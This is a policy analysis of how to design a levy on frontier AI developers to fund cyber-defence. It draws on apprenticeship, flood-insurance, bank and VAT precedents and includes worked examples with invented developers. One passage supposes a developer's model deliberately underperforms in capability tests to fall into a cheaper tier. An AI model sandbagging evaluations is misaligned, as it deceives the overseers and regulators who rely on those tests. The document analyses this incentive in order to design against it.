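Britain's apprenticeship levy resembles a credit of more than 100%. Since April 2017, employers have paid 0.5% of their pay bill above £3 million into an account. The government adds 10%, and the employer has 24 months to spend the money on apprenticeships. An employer with a £10 million pay bill pays £35,000 and, if all its staff live in England, gets £38,500 to spend. The employer therefore has little reason to ask whether qualifying training is worth the cost.

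The most favourable evidence comes from Patrignani, Conlon and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of the Apprenticeship Levy on Apprenticeships and other training outcomes*. They matched learners to employers and compared 2015/16 with 2018/19. Among employers not far above the levy threshold, the change in new apprenticeships per 100 employees was 0.1 to 0.5 higher than at similar employers that didn't pay the levy. This is a sizeable effect, since the starting level was about one per 100 employees for each of the two lower levels of apprenticeship. The researchers found no matching fall in other training.

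However, their figures for other training came from records of publicly funded courses. If an employer relabelled its in-house management course as an apprenticeship, the data would show a new apprentice but no drop in other training. Other reforms also took effect at about the same time as the levy.

There are good reasons to suspect relabelling. CIPD, the professional body for human resources, warned of it in 2016, before the levy began. *Runaway training*, by the education think tank EDSK, found that 46% of apprentices had worked for their employer for at least six months before starting. EDSK also counted £551 million of spending on management training and professional courses. In 2023–24, £430 million went on apprenticeships for people who already had degrees, according to the Fabian Society's *Levying Up* (2025). These figures don't prove that employers would have paid for the training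 themselves, but experienced staff with degrees are the people they were most likely to train anyway.

The Learning and Work Institute's *Flex and match* (2025) reports that apprenticeship numbers have fallen 34% since 2015–16. Other reforms could account for much of the fall, which weakens it as evidence against the apprenticeship levy.

The government has since tried to change what levy money can be spent on. In 2024 it said employers would have to fund more master's-level apprenticeships outside the levy, as Skills England's *Evidence on defunding of level 7 apprenticeships* (2026) describes. It also planned to let employers spend levy money on other kinds of training. The IFS, a public finance research institute, warned that this could mean paying for more courses that firms would have bought anyway, even if the courses had to come from an approved list. For AI developers' credits, a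 short list of eligible spending that the regulator reviews every year would be safer than a broad one that it has to narrow later.

### Discounts on American flood insurance

The US government's Community Rating System gives residents cheaper federal flood insurance if their community exceeds the minimum floodplain management standards that every community in the insurance programme must meet. FEMA's *Community Rating System Discount* (2024) explains that only standards above this minimum count. This baseline is simpler because nobody has to work out what each town would have done without the discount.

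Communities can earn points for more than 100 activities in four categories, according to ISO Mitigation's *Community Rating System (CRS) Program*. In the discount table in FEMA's *Community Rating System*, the first 500 points reduce premiums in high-risk areas by 5%, and each further 500 points add 5 percentage points to the discount, up to 45%. A household with a $1,000 premium would save $200 in a town with 2,000 points.

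Some activities seem to work much better than others. The Environmental Defense Fund's *FEMA's Community Rating System is Crucial in Mitigating Flood Damages* found that communities that bought out or relocated buildings on floodplains, and raised or floodproofed others, reported 20% to 30% less in damage claims than communities that didn't. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the activities may not explain the whole gap. The study also found problems with the programme's fairness and efficiency.

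Policymakers designing an AI levy could copy the minimum standard and the published list. They should be more careful about giving credit for activity alone, because a developer can do a lot of defensive work without making anyone much safer.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Project Glasswing shows that a large amount of defensive work can produce few fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. As of 2 November, Anthropic put the number of flaws found at 37,966. Its public register listed 7,349, of which Garrity counted 5,276 as valid and distinct. The software's maintainers had fixed 217.

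A credit for each flaw found would therefore have paid for about 175 flaws for every one fixed. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since many reports were recent and the register may not show every repair. But Anthropic had added 4,613 findings since September, and only 15 more fixes had appeared.

The work of checking reports has also moved to maintainers, many of whom are short of time and money. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 did not identify a vulnerability.

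Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said the company's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Announcing its wider Cyber Mission the same day, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". A credit should therefore pay for confirmed repairs, and for grants that let maintainers hire people to check reports and write patches.

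### Valuing donated model access

Developers have mostly promised access to their own models. Anthropic initially committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to Glasswing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes OpenAI's $1 billion as credit toward its own products.

List prices overstate what this access costs a developer. Anthropic priced the Glasswing model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A scan using 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens would have a list price of $500, but the developer pays only for the computing needed to run it.

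Public figures for the cost of serving customers vary widely. Sacra reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its computing and infrastructure expense, or about 58 cents of expense per dollar of revenue. That expense covers more than serving customers, so the cost of serving them should be lower. The margin in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* would imply a cost of 15 cents per dollar of revenue, if it measures the profit on serving customers.

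Suppose providing access costs 30 cents per dollar of list price. A developer that gives away $100 million of access at list price spends $30 million. If the state values the gift at list price and allows a 50% credit, the developer saves $50 million and makes a $20 million profit, even if nobody needed the access. If the state values the gift at cost, the credit is $15 million.

List price isn't even what many defenders would pay. OpenAI offers verified government bodies its standard cyber-defence access at half the commercial price.

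A regulator could value donated tokens at the developer's audited average cost for the year and count only tokens that defenders used. Training and technical support would count separately, at cost. Developers will object that when their chips are fully booked, a donated token displaces a paid one. Anthropic also had to buy expensive short-term computing in the third quarter, so serving extra users may have cost it more than the average. Both points are fair, but a regulator could hardly check which sale a donation had displaced.

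### Checking a claim

The regulator could process each claim in six steps:

1. **Eligible work.** It publishes a list of qualifying work and credit rates before the year starts, and rejects anything else.
2. **Baseline year.** It subtracts what the developer spent on the same work in a year before anyone proposed the credit, adjusted for revenue growth. If a common minimum is higher, it subtracts that instead.
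3. **Outcome checks.** It pays half of the credit for repairs at first, and the rest when maintainers or the operators of the systems confirm that the repairs work.
4. **Audit.** Auditors whom the regulator appoints compare the claim with invoices, staff records and the developer's other costs. A sudden fall in ordinary security spending would be a warning sign.
5. **Cap.** It limits the credit to a fixed share of the developer's levy, such as 20%, so that the fund can plan its own projects.
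6. **Clawback.** It recovers credit for false claims and adds a penalty, set by the same formula as for concealed incidents. If auditors catch one false claim in four, the penalty has to exceed three times the credit.

Once a developer reaches the cap, the credit gives it no reason to spend more, so the cap should be high enough that most honest claims fall below it.

Suppose Alder owes a levy of $40 million and claims credit for $50 million of spending.

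| Spending | Claimed | Eligible cost | Above the baseline | Rate | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing its own weights | $20 million | Nothing | Nothing | None | Nothing |
| Repairing open-source software | $20 million | $20 million | $12 million | 75% | $9 million |
| Donated access, at list price | $10 million | $3 million | $2 million | 50% | $1 million |

The credit comes to $10 million, and the 20% cap reduces it to $8 million. A flat 50% credit on everything Alder claimed would have cost the fund $25 million.

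## Setting thresholds, rates and combinations of bases

Two levies on the same base can give a developer very different incentives to reduce it. Much depends on whether the law fixes the rate or the total to be raised.

### A fixed rate or a fixed total

Suppose defence costs $100 million and all developers together have 100 units of the base, such as 100 million hours of use. The average charge is $1 million a unit. Under a fixed rate, a developer that adds a unit pays another $1 million. Under apportionment, it pays

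C × b ÷ B

where C is the total cost, b is the developer's own base and B is the base of all developers combined. One more unit raises its bill by about

C × (B − b) ÷ B²

A developer with 50 units pays $0.5 million more in total if it adds another. It owes $1 million for the new unit, but the unit also lowers the rate by about $10,000 per unit, which saves the developer $0.5 million on its other 50. Its rivals together save the same amount.

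| Developer's base, out of 100 | Bill | Cost of one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 million | $0.95 million |
| 50 | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| 90 | $90 million | $0.1 million |
| 100 (the only payer) | $100 million | Nothing |

Apportionment therefore gives the dominant developer the weakest reason to cut back. It also reduces what that developer can gain by underreporting, though its rivals pay whatever it saves. If the developer with 50 units reports only 40, it saves about $6 million, compared with $10 million under a fixed rate.

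Announcing a fixed rate each year doesn't fully solve the problem if the regulator later recovers any shortfall from the same firms. Ofcom, for example, carries any over- or under-recovery into the next year's fees. If the developer with 50 units cuts one, it saves $1 million, but the fund is then $1 million short and the developer pays about half of that the next year. Keeping the full incentive would require covering the shortfall from a reserve or general taxation.

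A fixed rate makes sense for costs that arise from how models are used, because these costs fall when misuse falls. Costs that arise from what models can do are different. Once hospitals have to patch their systems, the cost of patching stays the same however much misuse occurs, so it is better to apportion it among developers.

### Counting the base again

A legislature can measure the base at a past date, so that nothing a firm does later will change it. After two large American banks failed, FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Special Assessments Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* (2023) proposed charging other banks according to their uninsured deposits on 31 December 2022.

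Banks couldn't change what they had held on that date, but they could revise what they had reported, and Sagalow and Hayes (2023) found that 55 banks had restated their figures for the quarter. Bank of America's expected bill fell from $2.26 billion to $1.95 billion, and Huntington's from $199.0 million to $114.6 million. Some of the restatements may have been honest corrections. Bank of America said it had found internal accounts that it shouldn't have reported.

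On 17 July the finance chief of Zions, a rival bank, told the regulator that some large banks were reducing their reported figures, according to Banking Dive. A week later the FDIC told banks to fix statements that had "incorrectly" lowered the total, according to Reuters' *US FDIC presses banks to fix ‘inaccurate’ statements as new fee looms*. The FDIC named no banks, but it specified that deposits from within a banking group counted. At least 46 banks then revised their figures, mostly upwards, according to S&P Global's *Uninsured deposit restatements alter some banks' special assessment costs* (2023).

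An AI levy based on training compute could have the same problem, because developers can defensibly count compute in several ways. The regulator should settle the definition before it announces the charge, and accept a lower figure afterwards only if an auditor confirms it.

### Charging the whole base or only the excess

Suppose New York charged 1% of total revenue to every developer above its $500 million threshold. A developer with $500 million would owe nothing, and one with $501 million would owe about $5 million. If each extra dollar of sales brought 20 cents of profit before the levy, the developer would keep more profit by stopping at $500 million than by growing to anything below about $526 million. If the state charged 1% only on revenue above the threshold, the developer with $501 million would owe $10,000, and growing would still increase its profit.

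Economists call a jump in the amount owed a notch and a change in the marginal rate a kink. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews how people and firms cluster around both. New York's law has a notch, because a developer that crosses the threshold goes from owing nothing to owing a full share.

Britain's value-added tax (VAT) shows how strong the effect can be. Firms must register once their turnover passes a threshold, which was £85,000 in 2021/22. Tax authority figures in *The VAT cliff edge* show 21,752 businesses in the £1,000 band just below the threshold and 10,096 in the band just above.

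Even modest costs can make much larger firms limit their size. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) studied American banks, which faced stricter rules above $10 billion and $50 billion of assets. Many shrank to stay below these thresholds, although the estimated cost of crossing was only 0.41% of yearly profit at the lower one and a further 0.11% at the higher. By comparison, the invented New York levy would take 5% of profit from a firm with a 20% margin. Banks' own estimates of the cost were usually much larger than the researchers', so a regulator should be sceptical of developers' estimates of what a threshold costs them.

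Smaller steps give firms less reason to stay below a threshold. In 2019 American regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold for banks with lighter steps at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) finds that the rate at which banks grew past $50 billion roughly doubled after the change. Banks began to cluster below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion, but several still crossed.

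Firms don't always respond to thresholds, though. *Threshold-dependent tax enforcement and the size distribution of firms* found no clustering among German firms just below the sizes at which tax audits become much more frequent, probably because managing a firm's size is costly and some firms don't know where the thresholds are. An AI laboratory whose revenue doubles every year is unlikely to turn customers away to avoid a levy. Training compute is easier to hold down than revenue, because the developer chooses the size of each training run and can make up some of the difference by using more compute for inference. None of the thresholds compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) counts inference compute.

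A former American fee on health insurers had a gentler threshold. It divided a fixed sum among insurers with premiums above $25 million, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). The first $25 million didn't count, and only half of the next $25 million did, as the Congressional Research Service explains. An insurer with $60 million of premiums therefore had a base of $22.5 million. If New York ignored the first $500 million of revenue and counted half of the next $500 million, a developer with $600 million would have a base of $50 million.

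Exempting small firms need not reduce a levy's revenue much. Under the FDIC's proposal, banks with less than $5 billion of assets would have paid nothing, while those with more than $50 billion would have paid over 95% of the total.

### Thresholds that stand still

Leaving a threshold unchanged can make the clustering worse. *The impact of the frozen VAT registration threshold* (2023), from the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, projected that if the threshold stayed at £85,000 until 2026, the number of firms capping their turnover would rise from 23,000 to 44,000. The turnover lost would rise from £110 million to £350 million a year.

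AI thresholds go out of date much faster. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted two public models above 10²⁶ operations in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. The EU can update its compute threshold, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the law contains no formula for doing so automatically. The FDIC has begun to index its thresholds and raised more than 20 of them in one rule, according to KPMG.

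The law could set the compute threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, since indexing it to inflation would do almost nothing to keep up with growth in compute. If frontier compute doubled every six months, a model that matched the largest run today would fall below the threshold in about 20 months. Any model once liable should stay liable for its remaining copy costs. Otherwise, a dangerous open-weight model would become exempt just because newer models were bigger.

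### Lags, phase-ins, caps and minimum payments

Most apportioned levies use old data, because the regulator needs figures from every firm before it can calculate any bill. For the year starting in April 2027, Ofcom collected 2025 revenue figures by September 2026. It expects to publish the rate in March and start sending invoices in April, with payment due within 30 days. Firms with larger bills can pay in instalments.

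A levy based on the previous year's activity keeps its incentive only if developers expect the levy to last. The Tax Adviser explains that the health insurers' fee was based on the previous year's premiums. According to Tax Notes, Congress suspended the fee for 2017 and 2019 and repealed it for years after 2020. An insurer that expected the repeal could ignore the effect of its current sales on next year's bill. An AI law should make the debt arise when the activity takes place, even if the invoice comes later. A developer that closed its service in March would then still owe the levy for the months the service had run.

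Phasing in the charge over three years would give new payers time to adjust. But a developer could transfer its models to a new company every third year and start again at the lowest rate, so a successor should inherit the old company's place in the schedule.

Capping a developer's total bill is riskier because, once the developer reaches the cap, more activity adds nothing to its bill and other firms have to cover the difference, as with the EU's profit cap. Limiting how fast a bill can rise is safer, provided the developer pays the rest later. If bills could at most double each year and a developer's bill jumped from $10 million to $40 million, it would pay $20 million now and owe the other $20 million.

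A minimum payment of perhaps $50,000 would cover the cost of checking a return, even from a laboratory with no sales. It also discourages developers from splitting into several companies, because each company would owe the minimum. An exempt band encourages splitting, since each company could claim the exemption.

### Combining bases

In the Alder and Birch example, Birch's models cause $80 million of the $100 million defence bill, including $75 million from copies of its open-weight model. Birch has 10% of the two firms' combined revenue, 25% of their training compute and 20% of their users.

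| Rule | Birch pays | Gaming it makes harder | Cost in complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, half revenue and half compute | $17.5 million | Hiding one base, which now saves only half as much | Two returns, and lobbying over the weights |
| Revenue times a risk multiplier, using the EU bank range | $17 million | Winning customers by vetting them less | One return and an independent rater |
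| Larger of the revenue and compute shares | $22 million | Moving activity out of one base, such as by underpricing sales to an affiliate | Two full returns |
| Compute for coverage, revenue for the amount | $10 million | Shading a compute estimate, unless the developer is near the threshold | One exact return and one rough one |
| Separate levies for use and released weights | $80 million | Replacing paid sales with a free release | Several returns and totals, and disputes over which total a cost belongs to |

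Birch would pay no more than $25 million under any weighted average of revenue, compute and users, because an average can't exceed its highest component. Adding more measures of size would make the levy harder to game but wouldn't bring it much closer to the burden.

A different weakness of multiplying revenue by risk is that a developer with no sales owes nothing, however dangerous its models are. Errors also compound, so a developer that understated both its revenue and its risk by 20% would reduce the product by 36%.

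Taking the larger of two amounts, as H.R. 10044 does, is simplest with fixed rates. Under apportionment, the larger shares, 90% for Alder and 25% for Birch, add up to 115%, so the regulator has to scale them down. Even with fixed rates, the measure that gives the smaller amount has no effect on a developer's bill. Alder could use more training compute without paying more, as long as revenue still gave the larger amount.

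Using one base for coverage and another for the amount adds little administrative work and is probably worthwhile under any levy. If compute determines only which developers are covered, a 10% error in measuring it matters only near the threshold, so the regulator can save its auditors' time for the figure that determines the amount owed. But choosing who pays does not make the amounts reflect the burden.

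Separate levies match the burden here because the part from misuse is charged on users and the part from released weights is charged on publication. Faivre and Cen likewise treat AI tax instruments as compatible, each suited to a different point in the supply chain. The match would be worse in practice because nobody can measure the parts of the burden exactly. Dividing the levy also leaves fewer payers in each part. Birch is the only payer for released weights, so under apportionment it would owe the whole $75 million whatever it did next. A fixed charge for each release, announced in advance, would avoid this.

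### Payers that need special rules

A levy should treat a conglomerate as one payer for thresholds and exemptions, but only the group's AI activity should set the amount. The Federal Register's *Health Insurance Providers Fee* (2013) describes a fee that counted companies in a controlled group as a single insurer. Without that rule, an insurer with ten subsidiaries could have claimed the $25 million exemption ten times. Faivre and Cen warn that a levy on AI activities encourages firms to relabel them as something else, while a levy on everything an AI firm does encourages it to split up. The law should therefore make all members of a group jointly liable and require them to use the same method every year to divide mixed revenue between AI and other activities.

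New York's law may reach further than California's because it also covers models deployed in the state, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Collecting a levy from a foreign developer is harder, but if the developer sells through a local cloud company, the state could make that company withhold the levy from its payments to the developer. Ofcom exempts firms with little British revenue because it thought charging them like firms with a large presence in Britain would be disproportionate, as CMS explains. A defence levy shouldn't extend such an exemption to open-weight models, since a free model can have millions of local users and no local revenue.

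If a foreign developer with no local business publishes a dangerous model, the state may have nobody to bill for the resulting cost. General taxation should probably cover it, because charging domestic developers would make them pay for a competitor's decision that they couldn't prevent.

The law already has useful wording for domestic open-weight releases, since New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment. But a developer owes a share only if its revenue exceeds $500 million. A charge for released weights should drop that test and apply to any model that reaches a dangerous capability tier, so developers of harmless open models would pay nothing. A small laboratory might not have the money, and seizing its assets after release wouldn't bring the weights back, so the law could require it to post a bond before publishing.

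Companies that modify someone else's model should owe only for what they add. Suppose the release charge is $20 million for a tier 1 model and $50 million for a tier 2 model. A company that trains a published tier 1 model further, until it reaches tier 2, and then releases it would owe the $30 million difference. A company that adapts the same model for customer service, leaving it in tier 1, would owe nothing for the release. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on all training could push companies towards off-the-shelf models, even when further training would make their products better.

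The 2025 version of New York's law exempted accredited academic research, but the current definitions don't. They cover individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization", which probably leaves out state universities. A private university with large hospitals could easily have $500 million of revenue, so it would become a large frontier developer if it trained a big enough model, though few universities could afford to. A fair exemption would cover research models that stay inside the university, and would end if the university published a dangerous model or gave the weights to a company. Otherwise a developer could pay a university to do its training.

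### Warning signs and a review clause

*The Trouble with Bright Lines in Financial Regulation*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, warns that firms lobby to move, keep or evade numerical thresholds. Legislators can leave less room for lobbying by specifying in advance what evidence will trigger a change to a threshold.

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| A developer reports revenue or compute within 10% below a threshold two years running | Audit it, and replace any jump in the bill with a gradual increase |
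| Most amended returns lower the base | Clarify the definition and recheck every amended return |
| One developer has more than half the base | Use a fixed rate for any part of the levy meant to change behaviour |
| The base falls but misuse costs don't | Test other bases against the latest cost data |
| Small payers spend more on compliance than they owe | Raise the exemption or replace their returns with a flat payment |

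With so few developers, these signs can't prove gaming. A laboratory may have $480 million of revenue because that is what it sold. The review clause should therefore prompt an investigation before any change to the levy:

1. Each year, the regulator publishes the number of payers, the total base, the direction of amended returns and its latest estimate of defence costs.
2. If a warning sign appears, it has 90 days to propose the listed response or explain publicly why none is needed.
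3. Changes to thresholds and rates apply only to later activity, but corrections to false returns apply to past bills too.
4. Every three years, an independent reviewer compares payments with evidence of misuse and defence spending, and recommends whether to keep each base.
5. The levy ends after six years unless the legislature renews it, with a vote at least a year before it expires.

The early vote matters because hospitals sign security contracts that last several years. If the money stopped at short notice, they would have to cancel the work or pay for the rest themselves.

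## Testing a draft levy on five developers

A levy that divides a bill fairly between Alder and Birch could still fail for other kinds of developer. A legislature can check for this before it passes a law by calculating what a wider range of developers would owe. The five developers below and all their figures are invented.

| Developer | Training compute in a year (10²⁶ operations) | Revenue ($ billion) | Monthly users (millions) | Capability tier |
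|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a consumer assistant | 20 | 30 | 1,000 | 2 |
| B, an enterprise frontier laboratory | 40 | 60 | 100 | 3 |
| C, an open-weight laboratory | 10 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| D, a developer of large low-risk models | 20 | 8 | 50 | 1 |
| E, which uses its models only internally | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

C's 100 million users are those on its own service. Another 250 million people use copies of its model that C can't see, so the model has 350 million users in total.

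The levy has to raise $1 billion. Defence against tier 1 abilities costs $100 million, tier 2 adds $300 million and tier 3 adds $600 million. Under a tier base, the developers that have reached a tier split its cost equally, as in the airport game. D therefore pays $20 million, a fifth of the tier 1 cost. A and C each pay that plus a quarter of the $300 million, and B and E each pay both of those shares plus half of the $600 million.

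| Base | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 200 | 400 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Revenue | 300 | 600 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Users | 800 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Tiers | 95 | 395 | 95 | 20 | 395 |
| Half tiers, half users | 447.5 | 237.5 | 87.5 | 30 | 197.5 |
| Equal shares | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

All the bills are in millions of dollars. A's ranges from $95 million to $800 million, and E's from nothing to $395 million.

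### Measuring misallocation

The legislature needs to know what each developer's models cost others to judge these bills, and nobody has measured that. Suppose half of the $1 billion is divided by tier and half by true reach. A has 1,000 million of the 1,500 million users, so its burden is $333 million for reach plus half of its $95 million tier bill, or about $381 million. The burden is about $231 million for B, $164 million for C, $27 million for D and $198 million for E.

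A simple measure of how far the bills depart from these burdens is

misallocation = ½ × Σ |bill − burden|

The vertical bars mean that the sign of each difference doesn't matter. The sum counts every misplaced dollar twice, once for the firm that overpays and once for the firm that underpays, so the formula halves the total. Political scientists use the same calculation to compare parties' shares of seats with their shares of votes. Under the compute base, B overpays by $169 million and D by $173 million, so about $343 million of the $1 billion is charged to the wrong firms.

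Unlike R-squared, this measure is in dollars and doesn't depend on how sales respond to the levy. It also doesn't measure effects on incentives. The table gives the misallocation, in millions of dollars, for the assumed burden and for two extreme alternatives.

| Base | Burden half tiers, half reach | Burden follows only tiers | Burden follows only reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 343 | 295 | 600 |
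| Revenue | 423 | 470 | 590 |
| Users | 433 | 725 | 153 |
| Tiers | 362 | 0 | 723 |
| Half tiers, half users | 77 | 363 | 368 |
| Equal shares | 212 | 390 | 500 |

The combination of tiers and users looks far better than anything else in the first column, partly because the assumption gives the levy and the burden almost the same formula. They differ only in C's 250 million uncounted users, who account for the whole $77 million. If the state charged C a separate $77 million for publishing its weights, and reduced the amount divided by users to match, the misallocation would fall to about $6 million, but the state would have to know roughly how many people use the copies.

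Some of the improvement comes from averaging. A levy based half on compute and half on users needs no capability tests, and it misallocates $222 million, much less than either base alone. Developer A would pay too little under a levy based only on compute and too much under one based only on users, so combining the two partly cancels the errors.

The ranking of the six rules depends on what the burden follows. Compute comes second and users last if the burden follows only tiers, while users come first and tiers last if it follows only reach. The combination of tiers and users has the smallest worst case, at $368 million, and remains the best rule as long as tiers account for about 17% to 72% of the burden. These results support the combination more strongly than the $77 million figure does.

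Under the assumed burden, equal shares surprisingly work better than any single base, despite ignoring every difference between the developers. Revenue does worse than equal shares in all three columns, even though it requires returns and audits.

But this result depends heavily on E. If E didn't exist and the other four had to pay the same $1 billion, a revenue-based levy would misallocate $262 million under the same half-and-half assumption, compared with $292 million for equal shares and $329 million for tiers. Anyone who runs this test should therefore repeat it with each developer removed in turn. A legislature that expects few developers to keep powerful models to themselves has less reason to reject revenue than the table suggests.

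### What each developer could gain by gaming

Suppose A moves $15 billion of revenue to an affiliate that the levy doesn't cover. Total reported revenue falls from $100 billion to $85 billion. A's bill falls from $300 million to about $176 million, and B's rises from $600 million to about $706 million. Misallocation rises from $423 million to $543 million. Counting a developer and its affiliates as one payer would prevent this.

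The other bases allow different moves.

| Move | Payer's bill before | Payer's bill after | Who pays the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moves half its revenue to an affiliate | $300 million | $176 million | Mostly B |
| A sells through resellers and reports half its users | $800 million | $667 million | B and C pay $53 million more each, and D $27 million |
| A understates its compute by 30% | $200 million | $149 million | B pays half of it |
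| B's model underperforms in tests and B drops to tier 2 | $395 million | $95 million | E pays all of it |

Apportionment again limits what a dominant payer can gain, so A saves only 17% of its bill by halving its reported users. B's move is much more serious because it leaves E alone in tier 3, with a bill of $695 million on revenue of $1 billion.

If half the levy is based on tiers and half on users, developers save half as much from these last two kinds of gaming. A would save $67 million by hiding users, and B would save $150 million by deliberately failing a test.

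### Low-risk and low-revenue developers

D's assumed burden is about $27 million. D would pay $200 million under a compute base, 7.5 times its burden, because its models are large. It would pay three times its burden under a revenue base and one and a half times under a user base. Tiers are the only single base that doesn't overcharge D. Under a combination of tiers and users, it would pay $30 million, which is close enough to its burden.

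Even the $27 million may be too high, since it assumes that each of D's users does as much harm as each of A's. If D's users did no harm, its burden would be only the $10 million from its tier. The combined levy would then charge D three times its burden, but the extra $20 million is 0.25% of D's revenue, whereas D would owe 2.5% of its revenue under the compute base.

C and E have the opposite problem, in that even a perfectly accurate levy might drive them out of business. C's burden equals 16% of its revenue and E's equals about 20%. Misallocation doesn't measure this problem, because it compares bills with burdens, not with what firms can afford. A legislature might accept the closure of a laboratory that costs others more than it earns. Otherwise, it would have to let such firms pay over several years or find the money elsewhere.

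### Repeating the test with real data

An analyst could repeat the test for real developers in four steps:

1. Choose one completed period and collect compute, revenue, users and tiers for every developer.
2. Work out each developer's bill under each base.
3. Write down two or three possible burdens before calculating any misallocation, so that nobody can pick the burden that favours their preferred base.
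4. Repeat the calculation with the low and high estimates of each uncertain figure, and note which results change.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has a free dataset called *AI Companies* that is a good place to start. It covers revenue, users of each company's main products and spending on computing. Most of the figures come from company statements and press reports, and Epoch AI warns that individual figures aren't completely reliable.

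Revenue has the best public figures, at least for firms that sell little except AI. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, though the two firms account for partner sales differently. The period also matters a lot, since Anthropic's third-quarter revenue exceeded the $16.3 billion it took in during the whole first half (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

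Larger groups rarely report separately the figures a levy would need. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, had about $7.6 billion in AI revenue in the third quarter, but Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes this to computing leases and the coding tool Cursor as well as Grok. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) adds that the filing doesn't identify the customers' industries. SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic and Google, so a levy on the whole AI segment would charge it for other developers' work. Google's cloud revenue is also a poor measure of its AI sales, because it includes ordinary storage and computing.

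A revenue base would also raise little from China, which produces many of the best open-weight models. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the country's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

For compute, the best figures measure the wrong thing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five developers used at the end of 2025, expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. Dividing $1 billion by its central estimates gives these bills:

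| Developer | Capacity (H100 equivalents) | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | $284 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | $258 million |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | $194 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | $163 million |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | $100 million |

The capacity is used for inference and experiments as well as training. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research computing went on experiments, not final training runs. The estimates are also uncertain. Google DeepMind's 90% range runs from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million chips, so its bill could be anything from $182 million to $359 million even if the other four estimates were exact.

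Training compute for individual models is harder to find. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, but labels the figure speculative and puts the likely range at 0.5 to 2 × 10²⁶. The largest known run in Epoch AI's July 2026 data was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶. For newer models, an analyst may have only informal guesses. For example, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tentatively assigns 1.3 × 10²⁷ to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Epoch AI's *Model counts* projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, so a full test would need compute estimates for many more models.

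User numbers are easy to find but hard to compare. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gives 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app, while OpenAI usually reports weekly users of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Gemini hits 900 million users closing gap with ChatGPT fast* compares Gemini's 900 million monthly users in May with ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users in February. ChatGPT's monthly total must have been higher, since some people would have used it less than once a week. By October, OpenAI had announced 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, and Alphabet had announced more than 1 billion monthly users for Gemini.

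Anthropic publishes even less. It said only that its EU users were "well below" 45 million a month in the six months to October 2025. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's securities filing counts customers by what they spend, with 11,900 above $100,000. OpenAI publishes an EU figure for ChatGPT search but warns against using it for anything except compliance with EU law.

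One set of figures does use the same measure for three developers. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, the research firm Emarketer forecasts that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Gemini and 5.4% Claude. With these figures, $1 billion can be divided between OpenAI and Anthropic in three ways.

| Measure | OpenAI pays | Anthropic pays |
|---|---|---|
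| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $366 million | $634 million |
| Computing capacity, end of 2025 | $594 million | $406 million |
| Forecast American users, 2026 | $871 million | $129 million |

The figures use different dates and definitions, so they can't serve as draft bills. But the gap between the first row and the last is too large for better data to remove. OpenAI resembles A in having a huge consumer audience, and Anthropic resembles B, so each would have good reason to lobby for the base the other opposes.

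There is no common set of capability tiers yet. METR's time horizons could roughly rank models on software tasks, but not on biology. Outsiders would know only what a developer like E chose to disclose.

The true reach of open-weight models is also unknown, so an analyst has to try a range. If C's true reach were between 150 million and 1 billion people, the combined levy would misallocate between $18 million and $193 million under the half-and-half assumption. With that much money at stake, a regulator could justify spending several million dollars on a survey of the companies that run C's model.
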